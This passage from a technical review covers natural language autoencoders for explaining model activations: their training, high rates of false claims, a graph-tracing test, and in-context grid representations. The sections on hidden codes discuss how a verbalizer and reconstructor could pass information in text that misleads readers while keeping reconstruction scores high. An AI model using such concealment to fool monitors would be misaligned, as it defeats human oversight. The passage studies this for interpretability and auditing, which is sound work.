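Unlike an Activation Oracle, the verbalizer never receives a question that could suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this an advantage when an auditor has only a vague idea of what to look for.

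### The warm start on Claude's summaries

Training two plain copies of the target model this way does not work well. The verbalizer has never received a deep-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE rose, so the reconstructor was learning to recover activations from text that people couldn't understand.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary fine-tuning. They cut off passages of text at random points and save the target model's activation on the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then summarizes each passage by listing the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. For a passage on Korean history that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", the summary includes the unfinished name of the Joseon dynasty and the passage's genre, a formal chronicle of court politics.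 They train the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this fine-tuning, the FVE is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

Claude is prompted to summarize what the model must be "thinking about", but it sees only the text. A verbalizer therefore starts out describing text in the style of reports about a model's thoughts, and it keeps that style through the rest of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases and that they didn't study these carefully.

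### Two updates and their cost

In the main stage of training, the verbalizer describes a batch of activations, and then both the verbalizer and the reconstructor learn from those descriptions. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activations from the descriptions.

The verbalizer has no correct description to imitate, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the reconstruction error as its reward:

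$$r(h,z) = -\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2$$

For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the update makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A KL penalty discourages the verbalizer from writing very differently from how it did after the warm start. A similar penalty kept a self-explaining model's behaviour close to the original.

The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* reports an FVE of 0.712 on held-out text for Anthropic's public checkpoints. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain requires several times as much training as the last.

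Raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, so an auditor has to choose which parts to explain. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe free access through Neuronpedia to NLAs for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, which lets people try the method without training their own.

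### A more cautious inventor

Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method and published it in March 2026 under the name "cycle-consistent activation oracles". The name comes from translation, where a sentence translated into another language and back should roughly match the original. Chalnev used activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B and descriptions of up to 128 tokens. For the warm start, he used about 50,000 examples of the kind used to train Activation Oracles, instead of summaries written by Claude.

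The descriptions identified activations very well. When Chalnev turned a description back into an activation and searched 1,000 originals for the closest match, the correct one ranked first 95.7% of the time. But their content was much less accurate. In a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, for example, the description of one token was about Sarah giving away marbles.

Chalnev also tested how much of an activation's information the descriptions kept. GPT-5 read each description and answered a simple question about the original passage, while a linear probe answered from the activation itself. The probe always did better. It identified positive or negative sentiment 88.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for GPT-5 using the descriptions. On multiplication problems with two-digit answers, the descriptions never gave the right answer, although a probe could read the answer's first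 digit from the activation every time.

He concluded that the descriptions were usually guesses about the surrounding text, not good descriptions of the activation. His interim report covered one small model with a short training run, so its scores are weak evidence about larger NLAs. But most of the later evidence also shows a gap between identifying an activation and describing it.

### What improves with training

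Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the Claude NLAs in five settings where they knew some of the information that an activation should contain, such as a user's gender or occupation. The explanations became more informative in all five as training continued, though some gains were small. The NLA for Opus 4.6, for example, improved from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions. It had the lowest FVE of the three NLAs but the best results in four of the five settings, so comparing FVEs between target models isn't a good way to choose between NLAs.

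Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found the same trend with a stricter test. They paired very similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked a reader model who lent the book. They gave the reader either the explanation for the right text or the one for its partner. If the explanations mentioned only a loan and a book, swapping them would make no difference. After the warm start, the correct answer was about two to three times as likely with the right explanation as with the partner's. After a few hundred more training steps, it was about three to eleven times as likely.

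So reconstruction training puts more specific information into the text, but these tests don't show that the information is privileged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with the full input would probably do well on all of their tests. An NLA could also raise its FVE through text inversion, by quoting the input for the reconstructor to read. Explanations sometimes quote sentences from the input, but they can't always quote all of it because the training passages can be longer than the space the verbalizer has.

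### How many of the claims are false

An explanation can become more informative without becoming more accurate. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the target model had read the first line of a couplet about a man and a carrot, and the explanation included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the input.

To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims and checked them against the text. It judged about 64% of claims about themes to be true, but only 28% of claims about people, places and other named entities, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, the explanation for a passage on Korean historical records named a real chronicle, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which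 the passage did not mention.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing declined. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which is some reason to expect training to reduce false claims. But deleting a false claim hurt more if it was related to the text. Related false claims can evidently help the reconstructor, and the reward doesn't discourage them. Both effects were noisy, so the change in reconstruction error after deleting a claim is only weak evidence of whether that claim is true.

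Lek and colleagues found a worse trend in their three open models, where the share of false or unsupported claims rose with the FVE. In Anthropic's four released NLAs for open models, this share ranged from 76% for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B to 93% for Qwen2.5-7B. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation contained the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Two of these surnames look like garbled versions of "Grizzell".

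Lek and colleagues measured only whether the text supports a claim. If the target model concluded something the text doesn't say, they would count a correct report of that conclusion as unsupported. This can hardly explain most of the errors, since a singer's invented names and imaginary quotations are implausible as reports of the model's conclusions. But the percentages are error rates for claims about the text, and nobody has a comparable rate for claims about the model's reasoning.

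Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim about the final token was more likely to be true if it also appeared in explanations of earlier tokens. They therefore recommend reading explanations for recurring themes instead of single claims. But repetition isn't independent confirmation, because the same verbalizer writes every explanation and may repeat a mistake whenever the activations are similar.

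### Testing for a hidden code

Because the verbalizer and reconstructor are trained together, they could develop steganography, which means hiding information in text that looks like ordinary English. For example, the order of the snippets or the choice between two synonyms might carry information to the reconstructor that no reader would notice.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained a code that depended on exact wording or order. They paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French, and gave the results to the reconstructor. These changes preserve the meaning but would break such a code, so the FVE would fall sharply if the reconstructor relied on one. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

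Shortening the explanation to two or three sentences also reduced the FVE substantially, as did rewriting it to remove contradictions. Both changes remove information, so, as the researchers point out, the drops aren't clear evidence of a code. Still, contradictory claims can't both be true, so the second drop suggests that at least some of the statements that helped the reconstructor were false.

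The test has a gap, because translation into French preserves a false claim as well as a true one. If a verbalizer wrote "Sarah" whenever the text was about Alice, a reconstructor could learn that "Sarah" stands for Alice, and no paraphrase would remove the code. A milder version would resemble Gemma's machine-only synonym "lack".

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out. Take any rule $\sigma$ that swaps texts one for one, for example by exchanging "king" and "recipe" everywhere. Let the verbalizer apply the rule to everything it writes, and let the reconstructor undo it before reading:

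$$(\mathrm{AR}\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ\mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR}\circ\mathrm{AV}$$

The round trip is unchanged, and so is the FVE, but anyone who reads the text as English now learns something false. The proof shows only that such a code is possible. The warm start and the KL penalty make a wholesale swap unlikely, because the verbalizer starts out using words with their usual meanings.

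Denamganaï also tested for private codes. He had a reconstructor compare each explanation with several short accounts of the conversation, then repeated this with a reconstructor from a different model family that had never trained with the verbalizer that wrote the explanations. The outside reconstructor did as well on Qwen2.5-7B's explanations. It did worse on Gemma-3-12B's when the true account was in its original wording, so Gemma's verbalizer and its own reconstructor do seem to share some private conventions. This test is a useful addition to the paraphrase test because it changes the reconstructor instead of the text.

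### Starting from false statements

The strongest evidence against relying on reconstruction comes from a 2026 replication by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï cites as a real case of high FVE with misleading text. Zhang and Turner trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, but used 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. Their control, which left Anthropic's method unchanged, reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with Anthropic's 0.75 on the larger dataset.

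They then changed only Claude's summaries for the warm start. In the first experiment, they ended every summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed," an opinion Qwen presumably doesn't hold. After the warm start, the verbalizer ended every explanation with the same sentence. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about 12% of the run, the sentence had disappeared completely.

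The second addition was harder to remove. Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, for example by comparing a list in the text to the city's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. At the end, 2 of 1,000 mentioned it, and neither expressed affection for it.

These two results are encouraging because they show that an opinion Claude happens to put into the summaries doesn't necessarily end up in the explanations. This is probably because explanations are limited to 150 tokens. A sentence repeated for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor tell them apart, and an elaborate metaphor conveys less than a plain description of the same length. Training removed text that took up space without helping reconstruction, possibly regardless of whether the text was false.

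Zhang and Turner tested that directly in a third experiment. They asked Claude to identify the important features of each text, then write something related but completely false instead of reporting them. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Claude didn't always follow the instruction fully, and it nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly.

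Claude Opus 4.8 judged the results by splitting the explanations of 1,000 new texts into claims and scoring each claim from 0 to 1 for how well it fitted the text, with generous partial credit. Zhang and Turner call a claim that fits the text "plausible".

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when the reconstructor reads Claude's summaries, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
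| Final FVE | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false statements was at first much worse at reconstructing activations than the normal one. Reinforcement learning nearly closed this gap, yet 99.3% of the NLA's claims were still implausible. No one could have told from the two FVEs alone which NLA had learned from false statements.

The results in the normal column may be more worrying. In the run that started from false statements, the KL penalty presumably held the verbalizer close to those statements, so the result doesn't show how far reconstruction alone would have moved the text towards the truth. In the normal run, the same penalty should have protected the plausible claims, but their share still fell by nearly two thirds. Lek and colleagues' results support this finding. Their judge found 92.6% of the claims from Anthropic's own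 Qwen2.5-7B NLA to be false or unsupported, leaving 7.4%, very close to Zhang and Turner's 7.6%.

### How false text can rebuild an activation

Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. The first is that a small amount of true content is enough to reconstruct the activation. A typical explanation from these NLAs has three paragraphs, the last of which is about the token the activation came from. Zhang and Turner cite earlier work in which removing that paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two made hardly any difference. They also trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of Claude's summaries, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. The false summaries usually quoted the last words correctly, so they may have kept the part that matters most for reconstruction.

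The other explanation is that the claims are false in a systematic way. If Claude writes about Portuguese fishing villages for one kind of text and Japanese pottery for another, a reconstructor can learn which falsehood goes with which text. The Carthage experiments fit this explanation because what disappeared in them carried little or no information about the activation. The garbled surnames also fit it.

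Both explanations are probably partly right. In an example text about exercise machines, which breaks off in the middle of the word "exercise", both NLAs correctly gave the final fragment "exer" and wrote about exercise in general, but they invented nearly everything more specific. In tests with the NLA for Gemma 3 12B, *some observations about nla explanations* found that replacing a paragraph with one from a randomly chosen explanation consistently gave worse reconstructions than removing it. The reconstructor therefore doesn't ignore everything before the last paragraph, and wrong content can make its output less accurate.

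In a quick follow-up, an NLA was taught during the warm start to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of writing a description. It reached an FVE of 0.67, the same as a new control run, by inventing passages on roughly the right subject. For a text about recipes for the paleo diet, it wrote a rambling passage about low-carbohydrate cooking that ended on the correct last token. This was a single run that nobody has examined closely, but it suggests that quotations, descriptions and false statements can all lead to about the same FVE.

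These experiments used a small, fairly old model with little training data, and larger models may do better. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more true claims than any of Zhang and Turner's, even though its FVE was only 0.61. Different models judged the claims in the two studies, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Nobody has reported a false-start experiment on a model the size of Opus, so it is unclear how much of that NLA's accuracy comes from reading activations and how much from a stronger verbalizer making better guesses.

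### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues suspected that part of the problem is what the reward measures. The reconstructor has to commit to a single guess, and the best guess for a description $z$ is the average direction of all the activations that the verbalizer would describe that way. With every vector scaled to length 1, the lowest possible expected error is

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h-u\rVert_2^2 \,\big|\, z\big] = 2-2\,\lVert\mu(z)\rVert_2$$

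where $\mu(z)$ is that average. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point north, east, south or west. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west cancel out to an average of zero. The expected error stays at 2, the same as with no description, so the verbalizer earns nothing for a true and useful statement.

In Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a copy of the activation with random noise added, and must use the description to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either north or east, the description "east or west" rules out north. The table gives the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support. The reruns are NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves with the original reward.

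| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Rerun | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful to a reader model as those from the reruns, and they had fewer writing defects. So the false claims are not simply a result of making explanations informative. But most of Flow-NLA's claims were still unsupported, and its reward never compares a claim with the text. Lek and colleagues avoided using the text as feedback because it would bias explanations away from what the activation alone can provide. A verbalizer that learned to agree with the text might become more accurate about the input but less useful for finding anything that isn't in it.

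### Identifying an activation and describing it

Anthropic's announcement counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that this definition omits what makes something an explanation. For example, a description might say that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. Deleting the second claim, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might then barely change the reconstruction error. If the error did change, it would be because the new wording led the reconstructor to a different activation, which need not depend on whether the wording is true.

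True claims mattered more than false ones in the deletion test, which a defender of NLAs could cite as evidence that the reconstructor rewards truth. The paper argues that the test covered only claims about the input text, and that true claims about a text are naturally closest to it. Closeness would also explain why related falsehoods mattered more than unrelated ones, and it fits the false-start experiment better than a reward for truth does.

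Denamganaï measured the consequences for a reader. For each of about 95 real conversations, a model wrote a short true account and up to eight false ones, each of which changed one or two facts. A judge model then read only the NLA's explanation and picked the account that fitted. Some accounts are easy to pick without any evidence, so Denamganaï compared each judge's score $A$ with its score $A_0$ when it read an explanation of a different conversation:

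$$\text{gain} = \frac{A-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

A gain of 0% means that the explanation didn't help, and 100% means that it allowed perfect choices. The gain was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92% to 100% for a judge given the conversation itself. When the task was only to identify which of several conversations an explanation described, the gain from Qwen's explanations was between 58% and 74%.

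Some of the missing detail may never have been available to the verbalizer, because each explanation came from a single activation near the end of a conversation. Methods that worked directly from that activation also closed no more than about 30% of the gap. A second experiment avoids this problem by using prompts with a hint that caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

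A verbalizer that ignored the activation would produce unrelated text, and the FVE would be no better than 0. So with an FVE of 0.7, an auditor can be confident that the text depends on the activation and carries enough information for that particular reconstructor to rebuild most of it. The FVE doesn't show whether this information is privileged, because a garbled quotation of the model's input can score almost as well. It also doesn't show that any particular claim in the text is true of that input, let alone of the model's reasoning.

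An auditor can check claims about the input against the text. If most of the specific claims are wrong, the claims about reasoning from the same NLA deserve little trust without other evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such evidence by using edited explanations to steer the target model, checking whether signs that a model suspected it was being tested appeared when they should, and giving NLAs to auditing agents. Those results are a better reason than the FVE to think that NLAs can reveal something about how a model works.

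## Explaining relations and structures

Most of the explanations so far have been about single concepts, such as "city names". But much of what a model learns is about how things relate to one another, and a sentence about a relation can be wrong in more ways, because it has to get the objects, the relation and its direction right. "Italy is the capital of Rome" is false because it reverses the direction, even though it names the right objects and relation. If several relations form a structure, such as a family tree or a map, the explanation also has to make clear how they combine. Someone who reads that Anna is Ben's mother and that Ben is Carla's father should be able to work out that Anna is Carla's grandmother.

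The simulation score can't directly test explanations of relations, because it needs one number per token and a relation involves at least two objects. A description can also mention every object and still mix up who did what. Lek and colleagues' paired texts about lending a book can reveal this kind of mistake.

### Relations as maps between activations

Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how models get from a subject to an object, for example from "Miles Davis plays the" to "trumpet". By the middle layers, the activation $\mathbf{s}$ on "Miles Davis" already contains many facts about him. By the last layer, the model has computed an activation $\mathbf{o}$ from which it predicts "trumpet". The layers in between are complicated and non-linear, but the researchers asked whether one simple formula could replace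 them for a whole relation:

$$\mathbf{o} \approx \beta W_r\,\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}_r$$

The matrix $W_r$ and the vector $\mathbf{b}_r$ are the same for every musician. To find $W_r$, the researchers measured how small changes in $\mathbf{s}$ change $\mathbf{o}$ and averaged the results over eight examples. This average underestimates the size of the changes, so the constant $\beta$ corrects for it.

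They tried 47 relations, mainly in an older open model called GPT-J. For 48% of the relations, the formula predicted the same next token as the full model for most subjects. They could also run the formula backwards to work out how to edit the activation on "Miles Davis" so that the model would answer "guitar". Other relations did not fit the formula. For example, GPT-J can name the chief executives of some companies, but the formula often failed to reproduce its answers. Researchers are still studying which relations are linear, for example in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026).

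For a linear relation like "plays the instrument", an explanation can include the specific claim that the model applies roughly the same map to every musician. For chief executives, "the model looks up who runs the company" only restates the behaviour. Even a linear relation is hard to describe in detail. Adding a fixed vector without the matrix worked much less well, so a relation isn't a single direction, as a feature is. The phrase "plays the instrument" doesn't describe the matrix, which has about 16 million entries in a model whose activations contain about 4,000 numbers.

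### A grid of unrelated words

Researchers can rule out general knowledge by making up a structure, as PersonaQA does with invented people. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words at random on a 4-by-4 grid. A program repeatedly moved to a random horizontal or vertical neighbour and wrote down each word it visited. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B the resulting list, which began something like "apple bird milk sand", but not the grid, and had it predict the next word. Its score was the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbours on the grid.

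As the list got longer, the model's predictions improved and its activations took on the shape of the grid. To see this, Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over the last 50 words and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. In the later layers, the plot looked like the grid. They measured the fit with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j\rVert^2$$

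Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly, so the researchers concluded that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict. They found similar results for rings and hexagonal grids. When they arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the usual weekly order still dominated the activations, and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth strongest directions.

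They also tried shifting the current word's activation to another word's position in the plot. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the shift. Using three directions instead of two raised this to 68%. They describe the experiment as preliminary, but it is some evidence that the model uses the shape.

### Copying earlier word pairs

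*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Transformers contain attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Two kinds of head can together copy word pairs. A previous-token head records at each word which word came before it. An induction head then finds the words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word and makes the model more likely to predict them. If "bird" came after "apple" earlier in the list, the model predicts "bird" the next time it reads "apple". These predictions are always valid because consecutive words in the list are always neighbours on the grid.

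Arditi repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and switched off some of its 1,024 heads.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid shape in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Present |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | Present |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

The third row is the hardest to reconcile with the original interpretation, because the model kept the grid shape but lost most of its ability to predict the next word. Arditi suggests that the shape is a by-product of copying by previous-token heads, which mix some of the previous word's activation into the current one. The previous word is always a neighbour on the grid. In a small simulation, he gave 16 words random vectors and added to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors. One round was enough to make the plot look like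 a grid.

Park and colleagues rejected copying because the model improved more slowly than a copier would. But their hypothetical copier predicts perfectly as soon as a word has appeared once or, in a second version, twice. With 25 words, a given word already has a 98% chance of having appeared at least once after 100 random draws. A real copying circuit may need many more examples, so this comparison rules out only a perfect copier.

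If copying fully accounts for the model's behavior, "the words form a grid" describes the data but not the model's computation. The model would have a record of which word followed which, but would not use the grid as a whole. A listener could draw the grid perfectly from the explanation and still be wrong about how the model works.

### Evidence that the shape matters

Copying is probably not the whole explanation. Ransome (2026, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*) removed the three directions that contained most of the grid shape, and accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing three random directions made no difference. Switching off 32 copying heads lowered accuracy to 28%, and doing both lowered it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected from chance. The model therefore seems to use the three grid directions for something. However, random directions are a fairly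 weak control. They probably contain little information about these 16 words, while the removed directions may also help the model tell the words apart.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, conclude that copying and real inference about structure happen in parallel. They had Llama-3.1-8B read text that alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring, both made of the same 16 words. When the text contained equal amounts of each, both shapes appeared in the activations, in separate sets of directions. They then took the final activation from a run on one structure and patched it into a run on the other. At layer 30 of 32, this moved the predictions 99% of the way towards the structure the activation came from. The patch also made the model favour words that neighbour the current word in that structure but had never appeared next to it in the patched run's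 text.

That last result may reflect copying rather than inference about unseen pairs. The patched activation came from a run in which the model had read 1,400 words of the other walk, and a walk of that length would normally include every neighbouring pair. So near the end of the network, the activation may already contain a nearly finished prediction based on copying. The researchers' measure of fit, a version of Dirichlet energy, also doesn't support their case. It rose slightly with more context, from 0.785 to 0.828, when a better fit should have lowered it.

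A more direct test is to leave some pairs out of the text. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) assigned four words with related meanings, such as four animals, to each position on a hidden 4-by-4 grid. Each visit to a position showed Gemma-2-27B one of its four words at random. Certain word pairs never appeared together, though other words from the same two positions did. The model still rated the withheld neighbours above non-neighbours, but less clearly than pairs it had seen.

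Copying exact word pairs can't produce this result, but generalizing from them to similar words might. If "bread" has followed "dog", a model may predict "bread" after "cat" because the two animals are similar. The model would then have a list of paired categories rather than a grid. Hosseini and colleagues ran no interventions that could show whether the model does this.

Copying seems to explain most of the performance, though the grid-shaped directions also contribute. None of these experiments clearly shows a model using the grid to work out a relation it could not have got from similar pairs in the text.

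### Structures that models encode but struggle to use

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use such a structure for anything else. They call a representation "inert" in a context if the model encodes it but does not use it there. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B on square grids and straight lines of 16 or 25 words.

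Their first experiment changed only where the text appeared. The models reliably continued the walk with a valid word when it was at the start of their own reply, but they struggled when it was in the user's message and they had to begin a new reply, even though their activations fitted the structure at least as well in that case. Walks of 1,500 words did not help. The copying account may explain part of this, because an induction head looks up what followed the current token, and at the start of a new reply that token is no longer a word from the walk.

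In the second experiment, the models read a walk and then several examples of a rule that linked words by position, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it. The models then had to apply the rule to a new word. They did poorly overall, but reached about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid, both for one step down and for two.

Both results are weaker than they look. For one step down, guessing any neighbour seen in the walk would be right 33% of the time. For two steps down, a 4-by-4 grid has only eight pairs, and the prompt gave six of them as examples. If those six are all different, only four words remain: the one in the question, its answer and the two in the other pair. Choosing at random among the last three would also be right 33% of the time.

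When Lepori and colleagues wrote out the position of every word in the prompt, some models scored above 75% on the 4-by-4 grid, so the rule was not the models' main difficulty. The activations also fitted the grid less well on the words in the examples than on the same words in the walk, so the structure was apparently weaker when the task required it.

Closed reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did better but still had trouble. Lepori and colleagues gave models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families walks of 1,500 words on the grids, or 1,500 pairs of neighbours on the lines, and let the Gemini models write up to 5,000 tokens of reasoning. Some had moderate success on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash reached the maximum score when the prompt stated every position, so they too had trouble recovering and using the layout,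 not applying the rule. Telling the models the grid's size and that the rule was about positions also helped, but didn't produce perfect scores.

It isn't clear how much the written reasoning contributed. Turning it off sometimes improved Flash's results, while limiting Pro's reasoning to 128 tokens generally made its results worse. All these models date from 2025, and current ones may do much better.

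### Asking for a description

Describing a structure is one way of using it, and a model may encode a grid without being able to describe it. A model's answer that it sees no pattern is therefore weak evidence that its activations contain none. A correct description also shows little about the activations, because a reasoning model can list the word pairs in its written reasoning and work out the grid from the list, as could any other model that reads the same text.

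Lepori and colleagues tested descriptions directly by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash 1,000 random walks over 4-by-4 and 5-by-5 grids and asking them to describe the structure behind each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether each answer mentioned a grid of the right size. Both models did well but not perfectly.

The researchers acknowledge that this test was very lenient. An answer could pass without saying where any word belonged, although 16 words can be arranged on a 4-by-4 grid in about 2.6 trillion ways, counting rotations and mirror images as the same arrangement. Every walk also came from a square grid, so a model could pass by counting the different words and always answering "a square grid". Including rings and lines in the test would have caught this.

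An NLA reads the activations without needing the model to describe itself, but it describes one activation at a time, and the shape of the grid consists of distances between the activations of many words. Arditi found that individual activations tend to lie between the average for the current word and the average for the previous word. A good description of one activation might therefore mention a single pair, such as "plane" and "math", but not the whole layout. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not present NLAs as a way to show the geometry of activations or the algorithm a model runs. This limitation is important because geometry can matter to how a model works. For example, Anthropic has reported geometric structure behind how a model performs a counting task. Activation Oracles may be better suited to such questions, because they accept many activations at once.

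### A test on a 3-by-3 grid

A stricter test is to have a listener rebuild the structure from the explanation alone. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) has already used graph tracing on 3-by-3 grids, with a new arrangement of words in each of 200 trials. The following example is invented, but uses a grid of the same size:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| lamp | river | coin |
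| shoe | cloud | spoon |
| brick | tiger | piano |

Nine words form 36 pairs. Twelve of these are neighbours, 14 are two steps apart, and the other ten are further apart. Suppose the target model has read only eleven words: "lamp river coin spoon cloud shoe brick tiger piano tiger cloud". This text contains nine of the twelve neighbouring pairs. The missing ones are lamp–shoe, river–cloud and spoon–piano.

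An explainer describes the structure, and a listener who has seen only the description lists the pairs it believes are neighbours. It names ten, of which nine are correct:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{9}{10} = 0.90 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{9}{12} = 0.75$$

A listener who chose pairs at random would have an average precision of 12/36, or 0.33. Such a listener would get at least nine out of ten right only about once in 48,000 tries, so the explanation contains information about the grid.

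But if the text contains the same information, the listener should be compared with others who never receive the explanation, rather than with luck. Suppose the listener's nine correct pairs are exactly those in the text, and the wrong one is coin–cloud. The table compares this listener with two others who don't receive the explanation. The first copies the pairs from the text. The second also knows that the words form a 3-by-3 grid, and can fill in the missing pairs because these nine fit on such a grid in only one way, apart from rotations and mirror images. All three listeners work out the two-step pairs from their own lists of neighbours.

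| What the listener has | Neighbours: precision | Neighbours: recall | Two steps: precision | Two steps: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Pairs copied from the text | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| The same pairs and the grid's size | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The explanation did worse than copying, and a comparison with chance alone would have hidden this. The two-step pairs also show why the test should cover how relations combine. One wrong pair out of ten, coin–cloud, led to three wrong two-step answers out of eleven because the listener used it as a shortcut. Random guessing would have a precision of 0.39 for two-step pairs, so the explanation's advantage over chance is much smaller for them than for neighbours.

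Claims about direction need a separate check because the walk contains no information about which way is up. A statement like "river is to the right of lamp" would be a confabulation even though it matches the table above. Before its final appearance, "cloud" was followed only by "shoe", so a model that only copies earlier word sequences should predict "shoe" next. A model that uses the whole grid should also give some probability to "river", which has never been next to "cloud" in the text. This makes "river" a more informative prediction to check than "shoe".

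The checker can also compare the explanation with the structure in the activations, by averaging each word's activations and listing the twelve closest pairs. This is useful mainly while the context is incomplete, because once every pair has appeared, the text and the activations may well give the same grid. If the closest pairs include coin–cloud, the explanation's only error matches an error in the activations. That match is better evidence than the nine correct pairs that the explainer read the activations, because copying the text would never produce coin–cloud. If the activations instead place river and cloud close together, the explanation has missed something that the model encodes. Even a match would not show that the model uses these distances. Coin and cloud both appear next to spoon, so the mixing that Arditi describes could bring them closer together.

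Eleven words would probably be too few for a real model to learn the grid, and a much longer walk would include all twelve pairs. Deliberately keeping a few pairs out of a long walk would create another problem, because their absence would be good evidence that those words aren't neighbours. A larger grid may work better. A 5-by-5 grid has 40 neighbouring pairs, and a few will usually still be missing after 100 words, which is about the length at which Lepori and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B's activations fitted such a grid best.

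## Testing whether another agent can use the explanation

In the grid example, a listener had to rebuild a structure from its description. A similar test works for any explanation that implies how a model will behave. Suppose a model reads the record of a 62-year-old patient, predicts heart disease, and explains that age was decisive. A listener who believes this would expect a different answer for a 35-year-old with an otherwise identical record, and running the model on that record shows whether the listener is right.

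### One listener with the explanation and one without

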